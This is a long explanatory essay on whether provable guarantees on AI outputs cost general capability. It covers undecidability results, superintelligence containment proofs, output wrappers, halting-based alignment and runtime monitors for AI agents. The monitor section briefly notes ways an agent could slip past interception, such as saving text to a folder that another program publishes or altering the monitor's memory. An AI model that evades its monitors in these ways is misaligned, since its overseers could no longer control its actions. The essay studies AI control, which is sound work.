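# Do hard output guarantees trade off against general capability in AI systems?

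## What a hard guarantee is and why it is said to exclude general intelligence

A hard guarantee on an AI system is a property that holds in every run, by construction or by proof, as long as stated assumptions hold. For example, a company whose software reads a model's replies automatically will want a guarantee that every reply is valid JSON. Many people would like to have another guarantee, that no reply ever leads to harm, before anyone builds machines more capable than humans. According to a recurring argument, parts of which go back to Alan Turing, a system under such guarantees cannot be generally intelligent.

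### Outputs and consequences

JSON is a text format that programs use to exchange data. Its rules fit on a page and specify where brackets, commas and quotation marks can go. Here they serve as the *specification*, the formal statement of what is allowed. A short program can check whether a reply meets the specification without information about who will receive it or how they will use it. That makes "every reply is valid JSON" an *output-level guarantee*.

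"No reply ever leads to harm" is a *consequence-level guarantee*, because it concerns what happens in the world as a result of the system's output. The same sentence about a drug dose can help one patient and kill another. A proof would need a specification of harm and an *environment model*, a formal description of how the world responds to actions. Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, decline to specify harm and instead assume that some dangerous program exists. In their example, Alice may consider a program safe because it damages Bob and spares her, and the two of them may agree that a program is safe even though it harms Eve.

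Hard guarantees differ from *statistical guarantees*, which bound how often a property fails, at a stated confidence. If testers draw 3,000 requests at random and every reply is valid JSON, they can state with 95 percent confidence that fewer than about one reply in 1,000 is invalid, provided later requests resemble the sample. That bound still allows for about a thousand invalid replies in a million. Software that restricts the model's output to the JSON grammar rules out invalid replies entirely, but only if the software has no bugs and no length limit cuts a reply off halfway.

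Many schemes for producing hard guarantees combine a *sound checker* with a *safe default*. A sound checker never approves a violation, although it may reject acceptable outputs. A safe default is an output that the specification permits in every situation, such as abstaining or doing nothing. The software emits the model's proposed output if the checker approves it, and emits the default otherwise. Every emitted output is therefore permitted, however bad the model is. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a checker that rejects everything is sound, but it makes the system useless. If the specification requires valid JSON, the default can be an empty pair of braces. If the specification forbids harm, it is less clear that a safe default exists, because a caller to an emergency line may die if the system doesn't respond.

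### What a guarantee costs

The *capability cost* of a guarantee is performance without it minus performance with it. To make this exact, take an agent's *policy*, the rule by which it chooses actions, and give every policy π a score J(π), for instance the share of tasks it completes. Let V be the best score that any policy can reach, C the set of policies that the guarantee permits, and V(C) the best score within that set. Then

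V(C) = max { J(π) : π in C } ≤ max { J(π) : any π } = V,

because every policy in C is also a candidate for the maximum on the right. Equality holds exactly when some optimal policy lies in C. If one does, it scores V and so V(C) = V; and if V(C) = V, the policy in C that reaches this score is itself optimal. (This supposes that some policy actually attains each maximum.)

The difference V − V(C) is the ideal cost, which is never negative. Its size depends on which good policies C contains. Any text can go inside a JSON string, so for every policy that writes poems or proofs, another writes the same text in JSON. The ideal cost of requiring JSON is therefore zero if the scorer accepts the wrapping. Stephen Wolfram, the physicist and software developer, describes a contrasting case in an interview excerpted in *Steven Wolfram on AI Alignment*. Wolfram had connected ChatGPT to a tool that could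 run the code it wrote, but hesitated to let that code run on a personal computer. A rule against modifying any file would have addressed part of the worry, but it would also have blocked a lot of useful work. Every top-scoring policy changes a file at some point, so under this rule C contains none of them.

The capability that a given trained model loses in practice is a separate quantity, and it can be negative. Suppose a model answers 900 of 1,000 requests correctly and fails another 50 because of a missing bracket. A constraint that forces valid JSON fixes 40 of those 50 but, by interfering with the model's wording, makes 10 correct answers wrong. The score rises from 90 to 93 percent, so the capability loss is minus three points. This is consistent with the inequality because V and V(C) describe the best possible policies, and this model is not one of them.

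### What counts as general

In the argument, general capability means success across an open range of tasks, including tasks that nobody listed in advance. Panigrahy and Sharan (2025) concede in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning* that artificial general intelligence (AGI) has no agreed definition, but the term usually means a system at least as capable as humans across diverse tasks. Their definition of human-level reasoning is much stricter. It requires the system to have a non-zero chance of solving every task instance for which a human has a provably correct solution, so a single such instance on which it has no chance disqualifies it.

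Developers measure general capability by running a model on test tasks from many fields and reporting the share it gets right, a figure that one unusual instance barely changes. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) instead defines a general system as one that is Turing-complete (able to carry out any computation, given enough time and memory) and able to modify itself without limit, regardless of its test scores.

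### The argument from infallibility

Turing's *Lecture on the Automatic Computing Engine*, given to the London Mathematical Society on 20 February 1947, describes an electronic computer then in development. Towards the end, Turing takes up an objection to the idea of an intelligent machine. Logicians had shown that for certain logical systems no machine can distinguish the provable formulas from the unprovable ones with certainty. A machine built for this task must therefore sometimes fail to answer, whereas a mathematician, according to the objection, would look for new methods of proof and eventually find an answer.

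In a lecture, Turing asked for "fair play" for the machine. He wanted it to be allowed to give an occasional wrong answer instead of no answer, since mathematicians also blunder when they try new techniques and people do not hold it against them. He argued that "if a machine is expected to be infallible, it cannot also be intelligent". He thought several theorems came close to stating exactly that, but added that they leave open how much intelligence a machine may show without any claim to infallibility. Turing used this much-quoted line to argue against demanding perfection from machines, although on its own it reads like a limit on them.

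Panigrahy and Sharan state this idea formally. They call a system accurate if it never makes a false claim, which it can always avoid by abstaining, and trusted if its users assume it is accurate. They prove that a system that is both accurate and trusted cannot be a human-level reasoner by their strict definition. They add that the result does not cover looser definitions, which may work well in practice.

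A broader version comes from the philosopher Luciano Floridi and is so far a conjecture. Floridi (2025), in *A Conjecture on a Fundamental Trade-Off between Certainty and Scope*, defines a system's certainty as one minus its probability of error on the worst possible input. Scope is the Kolmogorov complexity of its inputs plus that of its outputs, where the Kolmogorov complexity of a thing is the length of the shortest program that generates it. The conjecture is that for every sufficiently expressive system

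certainty × scope ≤ k,

with the same constant k for all of them. A pocket calculator can be infallible because it handles so little. A model that takes in photographs and prose and puts out poems and code must, if the conjecture is true, err at some irreducible rate that no amount of training removes. The formula needs work: Floridi puts k below 1, while Kolmogorov complexity comes in whole bits, so as it stands it leaves practically no room for a perfectly certain system of any scope. Floridi suspects that the trade-off will turn out to be an empirical regularity, neither proved nor refuted.

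### The argument from undecidability

A question is *decidable* if some procedure that always finishes settles it correctly for every input. In forum debates, the argument from undecidability usually takes only a few lines. A general system can carry out any computation, so asking whether it will always behave safely is like asking whether an arbitrary program will always avoid some behaviour. Rice's theorem of 1953 rules out a procedure that answers such questions for all programs. Safety can therefore be proved only for restricted systems, which are no longer general.

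This view's best-known advocate is Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville. *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* (Yampolskiy, 2022) concludes that AI can at best be made safer, never 100 percent safe, and that anything less than 100 percent is inadequate where human survival is at stake. The paper deliberately considers the hardest case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself. Yampolskiy grants that a fixed program for playing tic-tac-toe can be verified line by line and is fully controllable. Yampolskiy also quotes an objection from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, that calling safe AI impossible makes a claim about every design anyone will ever think of, which one counterexample would refute. Yampolskiy responds by looking for impossibility in the mathematical sense, rather than the everyday sense of "I can't see any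 way to do that".

Gumbau Mezquita, who credits Yampolskiy with the term "unverifiability", gives what is probably the fullest recent statement of the argument for this exclusion. For systems that do not change, the claim is that no general method of certification can be at once infallible, complete and fast enough to use. For systems that rewrite themselves, the claim is that no algorithm can determine from today's certificate whether a safety property will survive the next rewrite. Only a system whose behaviour has stopped evolving could therefore hold a lasting certificate, and Gumbau Mezquita calls such a system narrow by definition. Gumbau Mezquita does accept that someone might verify one particular finite system at one moment.

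Franco and Gershenson apply the argument to present-day agents. A language model alone is finite: it has fixed weights and does a fixed amount of computation for each word it produces. If it is connected to a computer on which it can write and run programs, the combined system has no such bound, and whether it will ever run a program equivalent to some dangerous one is undecidable. *The Alignment Trap* (2025) lists three responses to such results: limiting AI to what verification can handle, accepting a risk that nobody can remove, or finding an approach to safety that does not check behaviour against a specification fixed in advance.

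### The argument from unpredictability

Wolfram's version rests on *computational irreducibility*. No formula or shortcut can predict the behaviour of some systems, including very simple programs, so the only way to learn what they will do is to run them step by step. Wolfram's explanation is that such a system is as computationally sophisticated as whatever is trying to predict it. *Will AIs Take All Our Jobs and End Human History—or Not?* (Wolfram, 2023) applies this to an AI that must "never do anything bad". It argues that once the behaviour of the AI or its surroundings is irreducible, no set of rules can guarantee the outcome, and the only systematic way around this is to build an AI that "can't make use of the full power of computation". Sawsan Haider's *The Impossibility of AI Containment* argues along similar lines. It defines complete control as fully predicting an AI's actions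 and having the AI meet safety requirements in every scenario, and cites a remark by Klein (2015) that if a system can do truly unexpected things, "by definition you cannot verify that it is safe".

Yudkowsky accepts the unpredictability but argues that one can still predict the outcome of an intelligent system's actions without predicting the actions themselves. The standard example is Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov. Anyone who could foresee each of its moves could play as well as it does, so whoever writes a superhuman chess program gives up the ability to predict its moves unaided, as Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* explains (Arbital is an online encyclopedia whose pages on AI are largely Yudkowsky's work). Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* asks the reader to imagine RandomBlue, a player that draws each move at random from the reader's own probabilities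 for Deep Blue's next move. The reader then has the same expectations about each player's next move, but a surprising move is bad news for Deep Blue's opponent and good news for RandomBlue's. In Yudkowsky's essay *Belief in Intelligence*, a friend drives a visitor to the airport through an unfamiliar city, and the visitor cannot predict any of the turns but is confident of arriving. A commenter on the essay finds this unmysterious, because with a thermostat set to 20°C one can also predict the temperature of the room without being able to predict when the heating will come on.

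These are expectations that rest on what the observer believes about the driver's skill and intentions. A hard guarantee needs less than that. A rule can hold for outputs that nobody can predict, so unpredictability alone does not rule out a guarantee. A chess program that picks each move from a list of legal moves will never play an illegal one, even if the people watching cannot understand its play. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* gives the example of a novice who cannot imagine everything a strong chess program might do on the board but still knows that it will not reach out and upset the board. Wolfram accepts this in principle. He writes that every irreducible system contains "pockets of computational reducibility", features that one can be sure of in advance, such as that the leftmost cell in some pattern will always be black.

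### The opposing claim

Others hold that provable constraint is compatible with general AI. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'*, from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, points out that Rice's theorem concerns a procedure that must work for arbitrary programs, while engineers prove properties of particular programs, including an operating system. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro go further and regard provable safety as the only way to keep control of very capable AI, which would make hard guarantees a condition of building it.

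## What the impossibility theorems prove

### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

The argument from undecidability goes back to Turing's 1936 proof that no program can correctly determine, for every program and input, whether the program halts or runs forever. Suppose there were a program H that takes any program P and any input x, always finishes, and correctly reports whether P halts on x. A programmer could then write a program D that takes the text of a program P, runs H to learn whether P halts when given its own text, and does the opposite of what H reports. When D runs on its own text, it loops forever if H reports that it halts, and halts if H reports that it runs forever. H is wrong in both cases, so no such H exists.

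Rice's theorem extends this from halting to almost all other properties of a program's behaviour. A property is behavioural if any two programs that give the same outputs for the same inputs either both have it or both lack it. "Never emits invalid JSON" is behavioural, but "has at most 100 lines" is not, because it depends on the program's text. If some programs have a behavioural property and others lack it, no procedure that always finishes can correctly tell, for every program, whether it has the property.

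The proof, a version of which Gumbau Mezquita gives in an appendix, turns a judge of behaviour into a judge of halting. Take the property "never emits a forbidden output". A program that runs forever in silence has it. Pick some program B that lacks it. To find out whether a program M halts on an input w, write a new program M′ that first simulates M on w, discards the result, and then does whatever B does. If M never halts, M′ never gets to its second stage and emits nothing. If M halts, M′ behaves exactly like B and sooner or later emits something forbidden. Anyone who could judge M′ would therefore know whether M halts on w, and the same trick works for every M and w. (If the silent program lacks the property, let B be a program that has it.)

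The impossibility theorems don't rule out proving how a particular program behaves. For example, we can tell from its code that a one-line program that prints 0 forever will never print 1.

### Harm in place of a forbidden output

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021) apply this proof to AI in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*. They assume, for the sake of argument, that someone has specified harm precisely. They model a superintelligent machine as a program R that takes the state of the world D as input and acts on the world through its output. To contain it, a function Control(R, D) must let R run on D if this harms nobody and disable it otherwise. Control relies on another function, Harm(R, D), which must always determine correctly whether running R on D would harm anyone.

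They then write a two-line program, HaltHarm(T, I). The first line runs a program T on an input I, and the second runs HarmHumans(), an explicit routine that harms people and finishes in finite time. HaltHarm harms people exactly when T halts on I, so a working Harm function would solve the halting problem. This is the same construction as M′, with HarmHumans() in place of B.

To extend the result from arbitrary programs to superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that the superintelligent program R can simulate every other program and that its language contains HarmHumans(). They conclude that no single algorithm solves every instance of the containment problem, and that in the best case a small rate of error remains. They also argue that engineers can't avoid the problem by keeping to programs they know how to verify. Verification, they say, works only for highly restricted programs,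 such as those for train scheduling, while a machine that helps with epidemics, poverty or climate change needs a Turing-complete language and the whole world as its input.

The ability to compute anything does not imply the ability to output anything, because a program that can simulate every other program may still send all its outputs through a filter. The theorem also defines Control as allowing every harmless run and stopping every harmful one, so it does not apply if some harmless runs may be blocked.

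Particular cases of a generally unsolvable problem can still be solved, as Alfonseca and colleagues' own example shows. A busy beaver is a Turing machine (a minimal abstract computer) that writes the most symbols on a blank tape before halting, among all machines with the same number of internal states. No algorithm can recognise busy beavers of every size. When Alfonseca and colleagues wrote, about 40 five-state machines looked as if they ran forever, but nobody had proved it. They reasoned that a superintelligence, with vastly more states, must be harder still. In 2024 an online collaboration settled all the five-state machines with a computer-checked proof, which confirmed the champion found in 1989, a machine that halts after 47,176,870 steps. The six-state case remains unsolved, and the difficulty does grow without bound, as Alfonseca and colleagues point out. But nobody designed these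 machines to be understood, and an engineer who wants a guarantee can choose a different kind of machine.

### A wrapper that Rice's theorem does not touch

Rice's theorem is about judging a program that someone hands over. It puts no obstacle in the way of writing a program so that it has the property. Let M be any system at all. Let J be a sound checker that always finishes, and let d(x) be a safe default for the request x. A wrapper W handles each request in three steps:

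1. Run M on x for at most N steps.
2. If M has finished with an output y and J approves y, emit y.
3. Otherwise emit d(x).

Like any system with a sound checker and a safe default, W emits only permitted outputs. It also always finishes, because M gets only N steps. *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) describes the same device for models that are sure to halt, with a "dummy output" as the default.

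The proof holds for any M, including the program M′ from the proof of Rice's theorem. Suppose B would emit something forbidden in response to a request. If the simulated program halts in time, M′ produces the forbidden output and J rejects it. If it doesn't, the time limit expires. W emits the default in both cases, without anyone having to determine whether the simulated program halts.

A checker can recognise a wrapper from its text, just as it can count lines. A checker that approves only wrapped programs is sound and fast. It rejects countless safe programs written in other forms, and by Rice's theorem every sound checker that always finishes must reject some safe programs. But if J approves every permitted output, any safe program that finishes within N steps on every request can be wrapped without changing its outputs. The checker accepts the wrapped version, so rejecting the original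 loses none of its capability.

The wrapper needs J, and it needs M to affect the world only through y and the few lines of W to run as written. For valid JSON, all three conditions can be met. For harm, J would have to correctly predict what happens after the output leaves the system. This is a different obstacle from the one Alfonseca and colleagues prove, since they assume from the start that harm has been specified.

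Undecidability returns, though, if y is a program that the user will run, because J cannot correctly decide for every program whether running it does harm. J can still be sound, for instance by approving only programs that come inside their own wrapper.

### Soundness, completeness and tractability

Gumbau Mezquita's static results, which are about systems that do not change, are meant to show that Rice's theorem can't be avoided by checking every state of a real computer, whose memory is finite. The difficulty arises when a guarantee must cover all finite systems instead of one, and for that case Gumbau Mezquita uses a theorem that Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950.

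By Trakhtenbrot's theorem, no algorithm can list exactly the sentences of first-order logic that hold in every finite structure. First-order logic is the standard language of "for all" and "there exists", and a structure is a collection of objects with relations between them. The proof again encodes the halting problem. For any Turing machine, one can write a sentence describing a finite table of times and tape cells, filled in according to the machine's rules and ending in a halting state. Some finite structure fits this description exactly when the machine halts, so the sentence's negation holds in every finite structure exactly when the machine runs forever. Gumbau Mezquita interprets the structures as possible configurations of hardware and surroundings, and the sentence as a safety property. An exhaustive search can certify the property for one configuration, but no algorithm can do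 this for all properties and all configurations at once.

Even the decidable part can take a lot of computation. Gumbau Mezquita argues that specifications for a self-improving agent need a logic with unrestricted recursion, and that checking them is PSPACE-hard in the worst case. PSPACE-hard means at least as hard as every problem a computer can solve with memory polynomial in the size of the input. Most computer scientists believe that some of those problems take more than polynomial time (that P ≠ PSPACE).

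This leads to a trilemma. If P ≠ PSPACE, no verifier can be sound, complete (approving everything that is safe) and tractable (running in polynomial time), because such a verifier would settle PSPACE-hard questions in polynomial time. The argument works, but Gumbau Mezquita also claims that no sub-exponential procedure exists for the worst cases, which does not follow from P ≠ PSPACE.

The trilemma applies to a verifier that must handle every specification and every system, and Gumbau Mezquita notes that it does not make each specification intractable. The paper uses chess as an example. Chess is finite, with about 10^44 positions, so the right move always exists, but no monitor could search through all the positions. This makes it hard to determine who wins, but a guarantee of legal play only requires checking that each move is legal, which is easy. Designers of checkers nearly always give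 up completeness and keep the other two properties, and as the wrapper shows, a checker can be very incomplete without reducing capability.

Gumbau Mezquita also makes a more practical claim, that every method that contains an AI takes something away from it. A shield (a monitor that blocks forbidden actions) prevents the agent from making decisions that the monitor's language cannot express. An agent that must attach a proof to each action cannot take safe actions whose proofs are too long. An agent that may plan only k steps ahead cannot account for later consequences, and one kept in a box loses contact with the world. Oversight by another general AI takes nothing away and, according to Gumbau Mezquita, fails to contain the AI for that reason.

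The theorems show that the permitted set C leaves out some policies under each of these methods, but not that it leaves out all the best ones. They also don't measure how much the exclusion matters. In chess, a ban on illegal moves removes nearly every conceivable policy but no good one, whereas a planning limit of three moves would badly weaken a strong player.

### A program that an accurate system cannot judge

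Panigrahy and Sharan come closer to the claim that guarantees and intelligence are incompatible, because they compare the constrained system with people. Their result first appeared in *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence* (2025).

Their theorem is that no system can be at once accurate (never wrong when it answers), trusted (assumed to be accurate) and a human-level reasoner (with some chance of solving anything a human can provably solve). A randomized system counts as accurate only if every answer it gives with non-zero probability is right. Trust belongs to a particular group of people, who may base it on a proof or on testing and may be mistaken. A system can also be accurate without anyone trusting it.

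The proof uses the task of deciding whether a program is well-behaved, which here means that it finishes on every input. Let A be a system that answers "well-behaved", "not well-behaved" or "don't know". Suppose for now that A always finishes and makes no use of chance. Consider this program G:

```
procedure G:
    if A(G) == "well-behaved":
        loop forever
    else:
        return 0
```

The first line names the program. The second runs A on the text of G itself, which is possible because a program can reproduce its own text. If A's verdict is "well-behaved", the third line makes G run forever, so the verdict is false. If A gives any other verdict, G reaches the last line, returns 0 and finishes.

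Suppose A is accurate. It cannot answer "well-behaved", because giving that answer would make it false. Without that answer, G reaches its last line and finishes, so G is well-behaved and the answer "not well-behaved" would also be false. A therefore has to abstain. People who trust A assume it is accurate, so they can use the same reasoning as a short proof that G finishes. They have solved an instance that A never solves, so A is not a human-level reasoner.

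A might run forever on some inputs, so G could get stuck on its second line. To allow for this, Panigrahy and Sharan use a program that never runs A. It takes as input a program P and a trace T, a purported step-by-step record of A running on P. It first checks that each step in T is one that A could have taken, and stops if any step is not. This check always finishes because T is finite. If the trace ends in any verdict other than "well-behaved", the program returns 0. If it ends in "well-behaved", the program runs P on the pair (P, T) and puts the word "Not" in front of whatever P returns. This run also finishes if A is accurate, because A then gives the verdict "well-behaved" only to programs that finish on every input.

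So the new program is well-behaved if A is accurate. Suppose A classifies this program as well-behaved in some run with trace T\*. Given its own text and T\* as input, the program would then have to return its own output with "Not" in front. A deterministic program cannot have two different outputs for the same input, so no such run exists.

Panigrahy and Sharan also prove a time-bounded version that applies even to finite hardware. For any number of steps T, they construct a program that runs A on the question of whether the program will still be running after T steps. If A answers yes, the program stops; otherwise it loops forever. An accurate A that takes less than about T steps must answer "don't know", yet anyone who trusts A to be accurate has a short proof that the program is still running at time T. They extend the results to planning and graph pathfinding by treating a program's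 states as positions and its steps as moves. Relaxing the accuracy requirement doesn't help much. If A always finishes and only has to give probabilities within 0.25 of the truth, there is a program that provably halts with probability at least 0.99 and on which A always abstains.

#### From "safe AGI" to "accurate reasoning"

The first version of Panigrahy and Sharan's paper used "safe" and "AGI" where the later version uses "accurate" and "human-level reasoning". The mathematics of the main theorem is the same, but the change in wording is a significant concession. Under the old definition, a system that gives correct instructions for making nerve gas is safe, while one that gets a harmless sum wrong is unsafe. Replacing "AGI" was also overdue, since the first version already allowed readers to take its definition as one of superintelligence. The theorem is about whether a system's claims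 are true, so it bears on harm only where a false claim would be harmful, as when a system certifies a faulty program for a hospital.

#### How much the self-referring instances cover

A must abstain on programs that ask A what they will do and then do the opposite. A script that only uses A to summarise documents poses no such difficulty, even if someone asks A whether the script will finish. Panigrahy and Sharan accept that an accurate system could still solve a vast number of interesting instances. They suggest, "somewhat more speculatively", that self-referring calls may not be implausible once systems are general enough. That may be right for adversarial settings, where someone gains by making A's predictions fail, but it is hard to think of ordinary work in which such calls would matter.

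There is a further reason not to count these instances as a price of accuracy. Take a deterministic A and drop the guarantee. If A now answers "well-behaved", G loops and the answer is wrong. If A answers "not well-behaved", G finishes and the answer is wrong again. An unconstrained A does no better on G than a constrained one, so the capability cost on this instance is zero. (Chance offers a loophole: a system that answers "well-behaved" very rarely makes G not quite certain to finish, and is then right when it gives the opposite answer. It is an odd thing to want from a verifier.)

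The construction also applies to humans, so by Panigrahy and Sharan's standard, an accurate and trusted human isn't a human-level reasoner either. A program could show its own text to Alice and give her a day to reply, then loop forever if she declares that it will finish and stop otherwise. If Alice never makes a false claim, she cannot declare that it will finish. Bob, who trusts her, can see that it will, and so can an AI system that takes Alice's accuracy as a premise.

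Panigrahy and Sharan distance themselves from John Lucas and Roger Penrose, who argued from Gödel's theorem that human mathematicians can do what no machine can. They cite the standard objection that people cannot be certain their own reasoning is sound. But when a reasoner's answer changes the fact it is about, only an onlooker can safely state that fact. This is true of any reasoner, whatever it is made of and however clever it is, which limits what follows from their theorem. One can train a successor to A that handles G correctly, but as Panigrahy and Sharan note, the successor will fail on a new program built around it.

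### The price of programs that always halt

Guarantees by construction do involve a tradeoff, which is easiest to see in total programming languages, where every program halts. A simple total language has arithmetic, if-statements and loops whose number of rounds is fixed before they start. Agda and Rocq, which people use to write computer-checked proofs, are far richer but also require every program to finish.

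No total language can express an interpreter for its own programs. Suppose a total language L had one, a program u such that u(p, x) is the output of program p on input x for every p in L. Then

d(p) = u(p, p) + 1

is also a program in L. Run on its own text, it gives d(d) = u(d, d) + 1 = d(d) + 1, and no number is one greater than itself. In an ordinary language the same definition does no damage, because d(d) simply never finishes. Here then is a useful, well-defined function that always gives an answer and that L cannot compute, although an ordinary language can.

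Even when a total language L can compute a function, the program may have to be far longer than an ordinary one. Manuel Blum proved this in *On the Size of Machines* (1967). For any computable growth rate f, such as f(n) = 2^n, there is a function that L can compute and that has an ordinary program of at most n characters, but whose shortest program in L is longer than f(n) characters.

The proof for languages like these is short. Let p₁, p₂, …, pₖ be all the programs in L with at most f(n) characters, and let g be the function that equals pᵢ(i) + 1 at each i from 1 to k and 0 everywhere else. Since g differs from each pᵢ at input i, no program in L of at most f(n) characters computes it. A longer program in L does, because g is a finite table followed by zeros, and L can store a table. An ordinary program can compute g by running the programs on the list, all of which halt. It needs only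 a fixed set of instructions and the number n, which takes about log n digits, so for large enough n it has fewer than n characters. With f(n) = 2^n, an ordinary program of a few pages can have no equivalent in L short enough to fit in the observable universe.

Almost none of this applies to computations that anyone could carry out, so it is less of an obstacle to AI with guarantees than it sounds. A total language can express an interpreter for ordinary programs as long as the interpreter has a step limit. The limit can be 2^200 steps, or about 10^60. A computer that had performed 10^18 steps every second since the Big Bang would have completed about 4 × 10^35. Every ordinary program that could ever finish in practice therefore has a total equivalent that is longer only by the text of the interpreter. Blum's enormous programs are the equivalents of short ordinary programs that would run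 past the step limit.

A guarantee that a system will stop within 10^60 steps is also useless to an operator. A useful limit must be much lower, and tasks that need more time will then fail. This loss of capability depends on the time limit and the tasks, and has little to do with Blum's theorem.

### Building AI from halting parts

Melo and colleagues want to build AI roughly the way one writes programs in a total language. They accept that no algorithm can tell whether an arbitrary AI is aligned, meaning that a given judge function approves its output for every input. But a designer can start from a finite set of models that provably have the desired property and operations that provably preserve it. Every AI composed from these parts also has the property, and infinitely many such AIs can be built.

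Melo and colleagues' simplest case is halting. A neural network with finitely many layers always halts, because each layer does a fixed amount of arithmetic. If its input has L bits, alignment is decidable because one could run the judge on all 2^L inputs. That is infeasible in practice. They mention a method that needs less computation, which enumerates the regions of input space on which the network behaves linearly, but they prefer to filter the outputs while the system runs.

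The halting guarantee no longer holds when the network runs in a loop. A language model generates text one piece at a time until it produces an end marker, which it might never do, so deployed systems cut it off after a set number of pieces. An agent adds an outer loop in which the model plans, uses tools and looks at the results. Some reasoning methods also deliberately keep the model running when it would otherwise stop. Melo and colleagues propose restoring the guarantee with a global step counter, or with a mechanism inside the model that drives it into a final state it cannot leave. They suggest a time frame of the order of 2^80 instead of 2^1,000,000. If these figures are numbers of steps, the computer in the last example would take two weeks to run 2^80 of them.

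They also suggest giving the agent a utility function

U(t, s) = R(s) − C(t),

where R(s) is the reward for reaching state s and C(t) is a cost that rises with time until it exceeds every possible reward. This is much weaker than a counter. A counter stops the system whatever the system computes, whereas a cost makes stopping attractive to an agent that really does maximise U, and nothing in the formula ensures that a trained model does.

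The whole agent probably doesn't need to halt, either. Melo and colleagues worry that if a system keeps running, the judge may never get to evaluate its output. But if every output must pass the judge before release, no unevaluated output gets out. An agent can run for years and emit only approved outputs, provided that the judge finishes each time. A failure to halt only means that no reply arrives, and a time limit on each step takes care of that. The more serious gap, which they acknowledge, is that somebody has to write the judge. Halting makes alignment decidable but doesn't make any system aligned, and they remark that the same method could produce a provably misaligned one.

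Gumbau Mezquita replies that restricting the question to finite, halting machines does not remove the difficulty. Each such machine can be checked individually, though bad cases take a great deal of computation. But a general AI needs a guarantee that covers whatever configuration it turns into next, and Trakhtenbrot's theorem rules out a guarantee over all finite configurations. This is a good argument against exhaustive checking, and the title of Melo and colleagues' paper does overstate its result.

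It does not refute their main proposal, though. Trakhtenbrot's theorem shows that no algorithm can decide every statement about all finite structures, but particular statements of that kind can have short proofs, including "for every system M, the wrapper W emits only permitted outputs." This statement covers the current M and any replacement, without anyone having to examine either. It stops applying if M can rewrite W, and Gumbau Mezquita's remaining results are about systems that modify themselves.

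## Which rules can be enforced from outside a system

The wrapper checks one output at a time, but an agent takes many actions, and some rules apply to those actions in combination. Since about 2000, computer security researchers have worked out which of these rules can be enforced by a *monitor*, a program that intercepts each action of another program, the target, before the action takes effect. Firewalls and the access checks in an operating system work this way. The theory does not depend on how the target chooses its actions, so it applies unchanged to an AI system even if nobody understands how that system works.

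Consider an office assistant, an AI agent that receives requests, reads files and sends email, under four rules:

- Address rule: every email goes to a well-formed address.
- No-send rule: the agent sends no email after reading a secret file.
- Answer rule: every request eventually gets an answer.
- Harm rule: no email harms its recipient.

### Safety and liveness

A *trace* is the sequence of events in one run, such as "request from Alice, read calendar, send email to Alice". It is infinite if the agent never stops. A rule is a *safety property* if every trace that breaks it has a finite beginning, or prefix, that no continuation can fix. The address rule is a safety property because once the agent sends an email to "bob@@example", the run has broken the rule whatever happens next. The no-send rule is also a safety property. The term has little to do with everyday safety, since "the agent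 never apologises" is a safety property too.

A rule is a *liveness property* if every finite trace has some continuation that satisfies it. The answer rule is an example because even if Alice has waited a year, the answer could still come tomorrow, so no finite trace breaks the rule. Many rules combine safety and liveness. "Every request gets exactly one answer" consists of a safety property (at most one answer) and a liveness property (at least one).

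### Monitors that can only halt the program

Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, proved that a monitor whose only power is to halt the target can enforce only safety properties. Such a monitor has information only about the current run so far, so each run must satisfy or break the rule on its own. The monitor can't allow a forbidden prefix that the target might make up for later, because the target might stop at any moment. If the monitor rejects a run, it does so after finitely many steps. Only safety properties meet all three conditions. The answer rule never gives the monitor grounds to halt the agent, because an open request can still get an answer until the monitor steps in.

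Schneider's main example is very close to the no-send rule. The monitor allows everything until the agent reads a secret file. After that, it halts the agent if it tries to send email. The monitor needs only one bit of memory, to record whether the agent has read a secret file, however complicated the agent is. Other rules need more memory. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, considers a payments assistant with a daily cap on transfers to each recipient, for which the monitor keeps a running total for each recipient each day.

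*Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* (2026) contains a computer-checked proof that such monitors work. The empty trace obeys the rule, and the monitor allows an action only if the trace would still obey the rule with that action added. The trace therefore obeys the rule at every length, whatever the agent proposes.

As with the wrapper, the guarantee depends on the right rule, correct code and complete interception. Complete interception is difficult. Schneider warns that a program may have many ways to send a message, some buried deep in the system, and that the definition of "send" has to cover them all. For example, an agent that can run code might save a text in a folder that another program publishes. The agent must also be unable to alter the monitor's memory.

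### Monitors that can edit

*Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) studies more powerful monitors called *edit automata*, which can also suppress an action or insert one of their own. The paper requires a monitor to be sound and *transparent*. Transparent means that a run that already obeys the rule comes out unchanged or equivalent, so the monitor takes no capability away from an agent that would have obeyed the rule anyway.

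Edit automata can enforce some rules that are not safety properties. Suppose every payment must eventually be followed by a confirmation. The monitor holds back each payment until the target issues the confirmation, then releases both, so an unconfirmed payment never goes out. The same method works for any reasonable rule that is what Ligatti and colleagues call an infinite renewal property. Under such a rule, an infinite run is valid exactly when it keeps reaching points at which the run so far obeys the rule. All safety properties and some liveness properties are of this type.

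The method only works if actions can be delayed. An agent often needs the result of one tool call to choose the next, and it may be unable to confirm a payment before it has the receipt. Ray therefore studies a gate that must allow or block each call before the call takes effect and can't undo it afterwards. Ray proves that such a gate can enforce exactly the safety properties whose permitted prefixes it can recognise with the memory and information it has, as long as the rule permits at least one run. The gate can't enforce the payment rule, because if it allows a payment, the confirmation may never follow, and if it blocks the payment, it also blocks runs in which the confirmation would have followed. Allowing the gate to replace one action with another does not let it enforce any more rules.

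Insertion does help enforce the answer rule. Whenever a request has been open for an hour, the monitor could send Alice a message saying that the assistant was unable to complete it. This guarantees some answer, but if the rule requires a correct one, the monitor would have to do the agent's job.

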